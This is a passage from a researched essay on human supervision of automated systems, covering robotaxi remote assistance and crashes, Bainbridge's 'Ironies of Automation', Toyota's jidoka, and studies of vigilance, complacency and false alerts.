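Shi and colleagues describe "event-based remote driving", in which a distant person drives the vehicle through a situation it cannot handle, and the vehicle then takes over again. Tesla's last resort is close to this. Shi and colleagues also report a proposed category called remote intervention, in which a person overrides the vehicle without driving it, such as by ordering a safe stop or releasing it to continue. Waymo's tool is hard to classify because the person orders a movement but does not steer continuously. The distinction matters because remote driving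 needs a good connection throughout, while advice can arrive a little late without much harm.

California's April 2026 rules define remote drivers and remote assistants separately, but require both to be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that remote assistants may also alert the automated driving system that it needs to fall back to a stop. Assistants can therefore do more than answer questions, but they may still get no chance to intervene if nobody is watching the vehicle.

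### After a collision

Waymo's Event Response Team, a specially trained group in the US, handles collisions. Its members deal with the police and tow trucks, talk to the passenger, and collect the photographs and sensor records that regulators require. A collision alert should reach staff in about a tenth of a second, which is still too late for them to prevent the collision.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how the work is divided between a driverless car and its remote staff. At about 8:30 am, a nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near a school and ran into the road from in front of that car. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit the child and stopped almost immediately, still in its lane. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision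 with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US crash investigators, an agent in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency number. The agent later gave the car directions to the kerb further up the street, where it waited for the police.

The agent had no part in the braking. People made the phone call and decided where the car should wait, and neither had to happen within a second or two. After the impact, the approach in the second view worked roughly as intended. That does not settle whether a careful driver would have been going slower past a queue of parents' cars, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

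A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 went much worse. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misled officials by pausing a video before the dragging began. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

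The second movement was meant to bring the car to a safe state. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and its rule for side impacts was to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in the lane, but it is terrible when a person is underneath. The car was much closer to a safe state after its first stop than while it was pulling over. That November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change this behaviour.

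A safe-state manoeuvre is therefore still driving. It depends on sensors and software that may just have made a mistake, and in this case it began before anyone had looked at the scene. One remedy is to keep the car still after any contact with a pedestrian until someone has checked the cameras. This fits the second view well enough, since the person would have time to look and the car would only have to stay stopped, although it would block a lane in the meantime.

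It is unclear whether the industry has adopted this remedy. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car stayed in its lane until an agent gave it directions. But Waymo's letter describes a system designed to pull over after a collision even if no agent has confirmed the collision. Waymo did not explain to Markey what determines whether the car stays in its lane or pulls over.

Companies generally reply that the on-board system doesn't need a rescuer and has a good record. Waymo reported that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Before every release, it tests the software's ability to reject unsafe suggestions. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's best-practice guide. Motional said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss involving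 its cars.

The mileage record is strong evidence that these cars rarely need a person to save them from a serious crash. It is weaker evidence about how they behave just after a crash, because such moments are rare and have little effect on the overall crash rate. Markey also asked for a list of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Waymo declined to provide one, although it publishes its descriptions of collisions through the federal regulator.

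### When stopping is the danger

Most automatic stops hurt nobody, but they can obstruct traffic. They can also endanger other people, since a car that stops in front of a fire engine delays the crew even as it lowers the risk to its own passengers. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority complained to the state about driverless cars that had stopped unexpectedly in traffic lanes for anything from minutes to hours. The stops clustered on downtown streets, bus routes and cycle routes. That August, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews.

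Until recently, California officials learned of these stops mainly from news reports and social media. The April 2026 rules require companies to report each time a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone drives or retrieves it. Each report must include how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Companies must also describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition, the standard term for the stable, stopped state a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not finish its trip.

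Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish minimal risk from a safe state, because the least risky option open to a vehicle may still be too risky. They add that a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up somewhere harmless. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the second driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe.

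The hardest case in their paper is a vehicle that asks for help at roadworks because its software cannot drive through them. A remote operator guides it in, but the connection gets worse halfway through and the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly. The operator was relying on the automated driving system as a backup, but it may not be able to stop the vehicle properly either, because it was never designed for roadworks. Metro engineers avoid this problem because a train can brake safely anywhere on the line without help from an operator or its driving software.

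Brettin and colleagues, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, propose that remote help should take a vehicle only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, if necessary with a separate system built only for that. They illustrate the idea with a worked example but have not tested it on the road. Under this rule, where remote operation is allowed would depend on the vehicle's ability to stop safely rather than on the quality of the phone network. The rule would also exclude some of the roadworks and other awkward places where vehicles most need help, unless companies pay for the extra system.

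## The third view: people should keep part of the control work

The first two views leave people with little to do while the automation runs normally. On the third view, this is a problem, because people keep their skills and their understanding of a process by controlling it. Its supporters think people should keep doing part of the control work every day, even where a machine could do all of it. The classic source for this view is "Ironies of Automation", a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London.

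### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can.
2. Operators still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. When the automation fails, this includes steadying the process by hand and finding the fault.
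3. Those tasks take skill, which fades without use.
4. They also take current knowledge of the process, which people build up while controlling it.
5. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and less other work. They are likely to have the opposite.
6. Between faults, operators must check that the automation is working properly. But the plant installed it because it makes these decisions better than they do, so they have no good standard to judge it by.

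Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a job that only someone already controlling the process could do.

The third step draws on studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while novices make it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may perform like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. The fourth step concerns preparation time. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but operators don't have that time when the automation fails suddenly.

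The sixth step is less convincing than the others. An operator can't check a computer's calculations as it makes them, but Bainbridge accepts that the operator may still judge whether the results are acceptable. For example, a dispatcher who could never check a route planner's arithmetic can still see that it has sent a lorry over a closed bridge.

The argument also depends on faults being rare. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, so the plants with the fewest faults may have to spend the most on training. Boredom is also a problem. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

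Strauch (2017) found in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, about three times as many as had cited a well-known 1980 paper on cockpit automation. Strauch, who had retired from the US accident investigation agency, thinks later accidents show that the problems remain. Accidents are a biased sample, though, since investigators seldom study a takeover that went well. Experiments are a better test, but their results are mixed. In one that Strauch cites, people controlling a system by hand noticed failures better than people monitoring an automated one. In another, cited by Bainbridge, manual control worked better for a single task, but an autopilot worked better in a cockpit simulator with much more going on.

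### When Bainbridge would leave the operator out

Bainbridge still wanted some responses automated. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down, much as the second view recommends. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to keep running, and the right response then depends on how quickly a failure develops. If the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual response is enough. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, an automatic system has to respond, whatever it costs to build. If no reliable system is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. When the time available is between seconds and minutes, operators can give themselves more time by taking actions they have rehearsed until they hardly need to think.

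Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift for operators who may have to take over. If that idea is "laughable" at a particular plant, it must provide simulator practice instead. Operators can learn how the process basically behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Training should also cover general strategies, since simulators can't reproduce unknown faults.

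Automation should "fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a growing leak hides the leak until it can compensate no further, so it should also report unusual corrections. If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. This means giving up some of the performance that the automation was meant to provide.

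### Advice instead of action

Software can keep operators involved by recommending actions and leaving the decision to them. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, planned to do this in 2016. The software would monitor the cooling water's boron, which absorbs neutrons and so affects the reactor's power. If the boron concentration needed to change, the software would recommend an action, and the operator could accept, modify or reject it. The designers also split the start-up into sequences, and operators would check the result of each one before starting the next. NuScale planned for operators to practise automated tasks manually at regular intervals as well, much like Bainbridge's hands-on periods.

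Bainbridge had doubts about having computers advise operators. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. If the operator only carries out the computer's instructions, the computer might as well carry them out itself.

Two experiments in the NRC review support these doubts. In 2001, Lorenz and colleagues gave students a program that helped them deal with faults in a simulated environmental control system. The lowest setting guided them through finding the fault, the middle setting named the fault and recommended what to do, and the highest also carried out the recommendation unless the student overrode it within 45 seconds. The program failed in 10% of trials, and the students then did worse if they had been using the middle or highest setting. In a similar study by Manzey and colleagues (2008), students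 went along with the automation in about half of the cases where it was wrong. The rate was about the same whether the automation only diagnosed the fault or also acted on the diagnosis.

Being able to approve or reject a recommendation is therefore not enough to keep someone in the loop. The students coped best with a failed program when they had been finding the faults themselves. NuScale's boron system gives the operator a finished recommendation, so it seems closer to the middle setting, although professional operators may question a recommendation more readily than students do.

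### Automation that changes with the workload

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does during the work. The machine takes on more tasks when the operator is overloaded and gives some back when things are quiet, which should keep the operator alert and their skills fresh. In an early version that Chu and Rouse tested in 1979, the computer took over decisions once an operator controlling by hand had one other task waiting, or once an operator using an autopilot had three.

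The designer has to choose what triggers the change. Operators generally prefer to give the command themselves, but that adds a task just when they are busy. The system can instead respond to their performance, but then it helps only after their performance has dropped. Heart rate and other bodily signals might give earlier warning, but they fluctuate quickly, and a system that follows them too closely could hand a task back and forth every few seconds.

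O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance and helps operators understand what the automation is doing. In one experiment, students supervising several uncrewed vehicles noticed changes on a map better when automatic help came on only after their own detection had slipped than when it was always on. Results for workload and situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) were mixed. Switching can also hurt performance. People playing Tetris did worse around the time control passed from them to the computer or back.

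Supporters mainly hope that adaptive automation will help people catch failures, but there is little evidence that it does. The review found only one direct test, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in 1996. Non-professionals in a flight simulation detected engine-monitoring failures about 66% better after a period of monitoring the engines themselves. But these periods came at set times, for one group regardless of how well its members were doing, and O'Hara and Higgins don't count scheduled changes as adaptive. The result arguably supports Bainbridge's simpler idea of a fixed hands-on period at least as much as it supports adaptive automation.

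Most of the studies in the review used students and simplified desktop tasks. Hardly any adaptive systems were in real use, and those that nuclear designers had developed all left the switching to the operator. General Electric's system for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, for example, lets operators choose manual, semi-automatic or automatic running. It also returns to manual when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. The return to manual gives a busy operator more to do, although the separate safety systems still act by themselves.

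The review also cites an analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 studies, which found that more automation improves the joint performance of people and machine while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. Similarly, a driving study found that drivers kept their lane less well after losing an aid that had guided them continuously than after losing one that had left them some of the steering. How much to automate therefore depends on how often the machine fails and on whether anyone needs to recover the situation by hand.

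### Toyota's looms and stop cords

Factories have tried the third view on a larger scale. At Toyota, the central idea is *jidoka*, which the company translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". Toyota traces it to 1896, when Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, developed a loom that stopped by itself when the weft thread broke. Other looms went on weaving faulty cloth until someone noticed, so someone had to stand and watch them. The device let that person look after other work and come when a machine stopped.

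Toyota's machines now detect faults in the same way, stop, and light up a display called an *andon* board. This half of jidoka resembles the second view.

The other half lets workers stop the line themselves. A worker who sees a problem pulls an overhead rope, called the andon cord, or presses a button. A numbered lamp shows where the problem is, but the line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", according to a 1992 company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) explains that a team leader comes to help in the meantime, and that section of the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before it gets there.

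Suppose a car takes 60 seconds to pass through a worker's station, and the worker pulls the cord after 20 because a bolt will not go in. The worker and the team leader then have up to 40 seconds to fix it without losing any production. If the team leader is busy elsewhere, the line stops. On the sixth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine goes ahead if the human does not respond, whereas here the line stops if the team leader does not respond. Because a pull does not always interrupt production, workers can raise a doubt before they are sure that anything is wrong.

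Toyota also insists that people learn to do a job well by hand before anyone automates it. It reasons that machines cannot improve by themselves, and that someone who has never done the work will not know what to improve. *Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (The Japan Times, 2014) reports that the company was replacing machines with people in parts of its Japanese plants for this reason. At its oldest plant, workers hammered glowing metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, the Toyota veteran behind the change, says in Toyota UK's *TNGA explained* that "an operator just pushing buttons doesn't know what is happening in the machine."

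The plant cut the material it wasted on crankshafts by about 10%, and Kawai also credited manual work with improvements to axle beams and chassis parts, according to the NZ Herald. Toyota was reporting on its own idea, and other changes may have contributed to these results. The company also kept using robots, and 760 of them took part in 96% of the production process at its Motomachi plant.

### Other car makers' retreats from automation

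Several other car makers have pulled back from heavy automation, but mostly for different reasons. Volkswagen opened Hall 54 at its Wolfsburg plant in 1983 and promised to automate 25% of final assembly there. According to the historical study *Volkswagen's Hall 54 and the Limits of Automation*, the company's experience led it to adopt "adapted automation" rather than give up on automation.

In February 2016, Mercedes-Benz said it was replacing some robots with people at Sindelfingen, its largest plant, because customers could choose among so many options, down to four kinds of tyre-valve cap, that the robots could not keep up. The head of production said in New Equipment Digest's *Why Mercedes Is Halting Robots' Reign on the Production Line* (2016) that a skilled crew could change over a production line in a weekend, whereas reprogramming the robots had taken weeks. To align one windscreen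 display, the company planned to replace two fixed robots with either a worker or a single lightweight movable machine.

Tesla returned some automated work to people in the spring of 2018, when it was struggling to build enough Model 3 cars. SupplyChainBrain reported that in an interview on 13 April, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, blamed a complicated network of conveyor belts that had not worked and that Tesla had removed. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’* (Korosec, 2018) quotes Musk calling excessive automation "my mistake" and adding that "humans are underrated". Soon afterwards, Tesla's *First Quarter 2018 Update* reported that people had taken back parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moves materials, and two steps of general assembly. Tesla called this temporary, still intended to automate the work fully, and said that automation had been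 very successful in most of Model 3 production.

Only Toyota brought people back so that they would understand the process. Mercedes wanted flexibility, and Tesla needed a working method while its engineers fixed the machines. These cases show that people could do some factory work that robots of the time could not. They provide little evidence about whether hands-on work makes people better supervisors, and the companies could reverse these decisions if robots improve.

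### Variability as an asset

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker (2024) make a more general case for human involvement. They argue that systems work only because people vary what they do. Designers have to imagine the work in advance, and the real work always differs from what they imagined, so people have to adjust. Engineers usually treat this variation as a source of error and try to reduce it with training, procedures and automation, but a design that constrains people more tightly can end up needing more improvisation.

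They take one example from operating theatres. New equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery had a display that did not suit the work. Before each operation, staff went through an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, labelling channels and rearranging the screen so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the machine never started up that way.

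This shows convincingly that people repair poor designs, often without the designers knowing. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way, and what is the stupidest thing they have to do to make a system work. But they don't compare how often improvisation helps with how often it causes harm, and they themselves want to keep variability "within acceptable limits". It also doesn't follow that people should keep routine control tasks, because a plant could automate those and still leave its staff free to improvise, though Bainbridge would ask how they would stay good at improvising.

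### Speed, errors and output

Critics of the third view say that people slow down fast processes. Bainbridge concedes this for failures that develop within seconds, such as those in the platoon of cars on Interstate 15. People can still make the slower decisions about a fast process, such as when to start it and what to aim for. Remote robotaxi staff have almost no such work to keep, because the car does all the everyday driving.

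People who do part of the work can also make mistakes in it. Tesla said in the same 2018 update that the Model 3 was its best-made car yet, largely because of automation, and that the factory was safer because machines had taken over awkward jobs such as fitting seats and wheels. One response is to have machines check people's work. Toyota connects some electric screwdrivers to a device that lights a red lamp if a screw still needs tightening. Bainbridge adds that people working by hand often see the effect of a mistake within seconds and correct it, but may get no such feedback when they make a mistake in setting up an automatic system. For most tasks, Bainbridge would check the effects of people's actions and let them choose the method.

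The objection about lost output is harder to answer. Tesla expected lower profit margins on the Model 3 in the medium term, partly because it needed extra labour where it had cut back automation. Mercedes claimed that employing more people saved money, but its reckoning included the weeks of production lost while engineers reprogrammed robots. An industry specialist points out in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Status quo, trends and challenges* that full automation also allows one failed station to stop much of the line and leave its workers idle.

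Companies usually limit the amount of work that people keep only for practice. Kawai had a manual line from 1970 shipped back from Toyota's first overseas plant, in Brazil, to make part of the gearbox for the Hiace van. Toyota runs the line to train engineers, although Kawai estimates that it is 50% less efficient than a fully automated one. A simulator would interrupt production less, but it can only reproduce faults that somebody has already thought of.

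## Whether people notice that an automated system has gone wrong

All three views depend on someone or something noticing a fault, and people miss faults for different reasons. Their attention to a dull display fades the longer they watch it, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also become complacent, checking a machine too little because it has been reliable. Sometimes the automation compensates for a fault and the display looks normal, so even close attention would not help.

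### Watching for rare signals

British aircrews in the Second World War used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were thoroughly trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test Mackworth devised, in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank white dial, one step a second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but volunteers who took a half-hour break recovered fully. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the attention of tank crews, gives it as about 10% in the first half-hour. Later experiments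 found that at least half of the final loss comes within 15 minutes.

Some volunteers did the test while waiting for a telephone message. When it came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Telling others that an aircraft would enter a danger zone, and that they should then expect more signals, made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that interruptions, breaks and feedback on performance can reduce the decline in detection over time, while urging people to pay attention has no effect. The telephone call therefore probably helped because it interrupted the task.

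Researchers still disagree about why people report fewer signals the longer they watch. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it just as well but want more evidence before reporting it because they have learned how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate also discuss a simpler possibility, that people stop looking at the display or start thinking about something else. A brighter signal would help someone whose perception has dulled, but not someone who is looking away from the display.

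People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, volunteers did the same task with many targets or few. With 16 targets in each 110-second block, they were missing about 17% by the end. With two per block, they missed 40% in the first block and 76% in the last, although the figure for any single block is imprecise because there were so few targets. In a search task modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when fewer than 1% did.

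Volunteers who watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car detected fewer as the drive went on. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, so a supervisor who seems to be doing nothing may still be getting tired.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested complacency with a simple flight simulation in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The 24 participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while automation managed four gauges. One of the gauges went out of range 16 times every ten minutes. The automation normally lit a red warning and corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

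For one group, the automation missed the same number of problems in every ten-minute block, either two or seven of the 16. For the other group, the number alternated between two and seven. After 40 minutes, the group with changing reliability was catching more than 80% of the problems the automation missed, while detection in the group with constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

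In this experiment, participants whose automation always missed two problems did no worse than those whose automation always missed seven. Its consistency therefore seems to have made them less watchful, which is slightly different from what engineers often say, that people check a machine less the more reliable it is. Both versions were far less reliable than real industrial equipment, though, and the pattern might change when failures are months apart.

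*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports results for 40 people in two experiments. The gap in detecting failures between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes, but people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very well in both conditions. The manual work on steering and fuel apparently drew attention away from the gauges, which complicates the third view. Manual practice did help people in Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, but they practised on the same gauges that they later had to monitor. Keeping an operator busy with some other task may do harm.

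*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in both experts and novices, and that simple practice did not overcome it. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1999 simulator study in which about half the drivers made complacent errors in an emergency. It also cites on-road videos in which people using Tesla's Autopilot showed signs of complacency and excessive trust.

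### Faults that the automation hides

Suppose a controller keeps a tank 60% full by adjusting an inlet valve, which is normally 40% open. A leak starts and grows, so the valve has to open by another 5 percentage points every hour. The level stays at 60% for 12 hours, until the valve is fully open, and then starts to fall. An operator watching only the level would see no sign of the leak during those 12 hours. An alarm set to sound when the valve passed 55% would alert the operator nine hours before the level began to fall.

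In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and the autopilot held the wings level by correcting harder and harder for the uneven thrust. The crew knew the engine had lost power but did not realise how close the autopilot was to its limit. The aircraft was starting to roll when the captain switched the autopilot off, and it fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

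Bainbridge's remedy, that automation should report unusual corrections, fits both cases. The cases also give the third view its best support on this question. Cabrall and colleagues cite Wickens and Kessel's argument that people controlling something by hand have an advantage because they feel physical forces and keep correcting errors. A pilot flying the 747 by hand would have felt the growing pull on the controls.

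### Trust and the decision to intervene

An operator who notices something odd still has to decide whether to step in. In *Trust and Human Intervention in Automated Systems*, Moray, Hiskes and colleagues pointed out that researchers had built few quantitative models of this decision. Neville Moray, John Lee and Bonnie Muir studied it with simulated pasteurisation plants. Volunteers could leave pumps and a heater on automatic or run them by hand, and the experimenters introduced faults such as a pump that delivered the wrong flow. The volunteers regularly rated how much they trusted the automation.

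Operators' trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. Muir and Moray also found that people watched a pump more closely the less they trusted it. But trust alone did not predict who would take over, because someone may distrust a machine but expect to do worse themselves. Lee and Moray therefore compared operators' trust in the automation with their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators tended to leave the plant on automatic when their trust was higher than their confidence, and to take over when it was lower. They also tended to stay with whichever method they were already using.

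For example, an operator who rates trust in the controller at 8 out of 10 and self-confidence at 6 leaves the controller running. If a fault lowers trust to 5, trust minus self-confidence falls to −1 and the operator is likely to take over. A colleague who also rates trust at 5 but self-confidence at 3, perhaps after months without practice, would probably leave the faulty controller running.

The model predicts what people will choose, and they may choose wrongly. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". False alerts encourage disuse. The hidden leak would encourage misuse, because the steady level gives the operator no reason to trust the automation less.

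### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still give mostly false alerts if faults are rare. Suppose it checks a fleet of machines a million times a week, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a real fault. It detects 99% of the faults and raises a false alert in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Each week, it detects 99 of the 100 faults but also raises 9,999 false alerts in the other 999,900 checks. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alerts are for real faults.

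In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *h* the share of faults detected and *f* the share of fault-free checks that raise an alert, the proportion of alerts that are real is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the probability of a fault, *p*, is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-alert rate, *f*. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would barely change that share, but cutting the false-alert rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the alerts real.

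If each alert takes a minute to check, the operators spend 168 hours a week on them, which is more than four full-time jobs. In any run of 100 alerts, there is a 37% chance that none is real. Operators who see so many false alerts will reasonably start to answer slowly or skip some. If they check only half the alerts at random, they find about 50 of the 100 faults, although the detector flagged 99. An alarm flood, in which many alerts arrive in quick succession, makes this worse.

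Few alerts from the radar on English motorways are now false, partly because stopped vehicles are common. Designers who can't lower the false-alert rate that far may make the machine wait before it reacts, as Uber did with its test cars.

### The Tempe crash

When Uber's automated driving system detected an emergency that required harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed, it waited one second before braking. The delay gave the system time to rule out a false alarm and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver during that second. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within those limits after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

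On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 44 mph (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

| Seconds before impact | The system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
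| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "unknown" and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
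| 0.02 | | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, which killed the woman. The system had tracked her for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered pedestrians doing so, and their training covered this.

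The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Prosecutors later charged the driver, who had been streaming a television show on a phone. The driver spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the street where the crash happened, during the previous lap.

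Uber had removed several other protections. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled both during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video.

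The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. But choosing to watch television is different from trying to watch the road and losing focus, so the crash is weak evidence about the limits of attention. It is better evidence about how supervision works as companies organise it in practice. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules, even though it usually checked the video only after someone reported a problem.

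### Measured effects of countermeasures

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's safety systems on and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. The NTSB's report does not measure how much the chime improved the drivers' attention.

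Cabrall and colleagues compared the attention monitoring that seven car makers offered around 2017. Only Cadillac used a camera to watch the driver. Most of the others relied on signs such as steering or touching the wheel, which a distracted driver can also do. Tesla's system began to slow the car about 30 seconds after its first warning, and a car at 65 mph travels nearly 900 metres in that time. The car's response when it detects inattention also matters. In a 2014 simulator study, drivers who got control back at fixed intervals drove better after the handover than those who got it back when they had looked away from the road for too long.

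Varying the work has clearer benefits. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the fall in detection. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals do better later when signals are rare. This is a good reason to plant practice faults in an operator's normal work.

The same chapter reports that people detect more signals when they hear them than when they see them, and still more when they both see and hear them. Touch may help too. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 people a vest that vibrated to show where hazards were coming from. When participants supervised a car, their average rating of their own situation awareness rose from 21.3 with screens alone to 25.5 with screens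 and the vest. When they supervised a drone, it rose from 16.0 to 21.5. Their workload ratings did not rise significantly. But a tone announced every hazard in all conditions, and participants had unlimited time to answer. The vest helped people locate hazards they already knew about, which is easier than noticing a silent failure.

### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

Unlike people watching Mackworth's clock, real operators talk to colleagues, answer calls and move around. Many real faults also stay visible until someone deals with them, whereas the clock's skip was gone in a moment. Detection sometimes declines little in more complex tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources of signals for several hours and their detection fell little or not at all. They still missed many signals throughout, though, and in another experiment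 with three displays, detection fell unusually fast.

Laboratory experiments may also understate the problem, because participants know that a researcher is watching them and they go home after an hour or two. The clock skipped about 36 times an hour, whereas a safety driver may go for weeks without needing to prevent a crash. The wartime radar observers missed submarines even when the submarines were real. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to a control room or a car, but people there probably have the same general difficulty.

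The evidence favours the second view when a fault gives no alarm and needs a response within seconds. Designers should not count on a person to catch such a fault. The first view is reasonable where a reliable alert calls in the operator, as with the motorway radar, or where the fault develops slowly on a display that shows what the automation is correcting. The evidence supports the third view only when people practise the same task they will later monitor. The second view has a serious gap, because a machine that does not detect its own error will not stop or alert the operator. Uber's system detected no emergency for more than four seconds. The remedy in such cases is a separate detector, such as the Volvo braking system that Uber switched off.

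Better field data could test this conclusion. Companies publish how often safety drivers take over, but those counts leave out the times a driver should have taken over and did not. Companies could replay a random sample of drives and publish the number of takeovers and missed takeovers, along with how long the driver had been on shift. National Highways could check its control-room logs for the 140 stopped vehicles that its radar missed in the 2025 tests. The logs should show how many of them an operator found anyway, and how long it took.

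## Whether people can understand a failure and act in time

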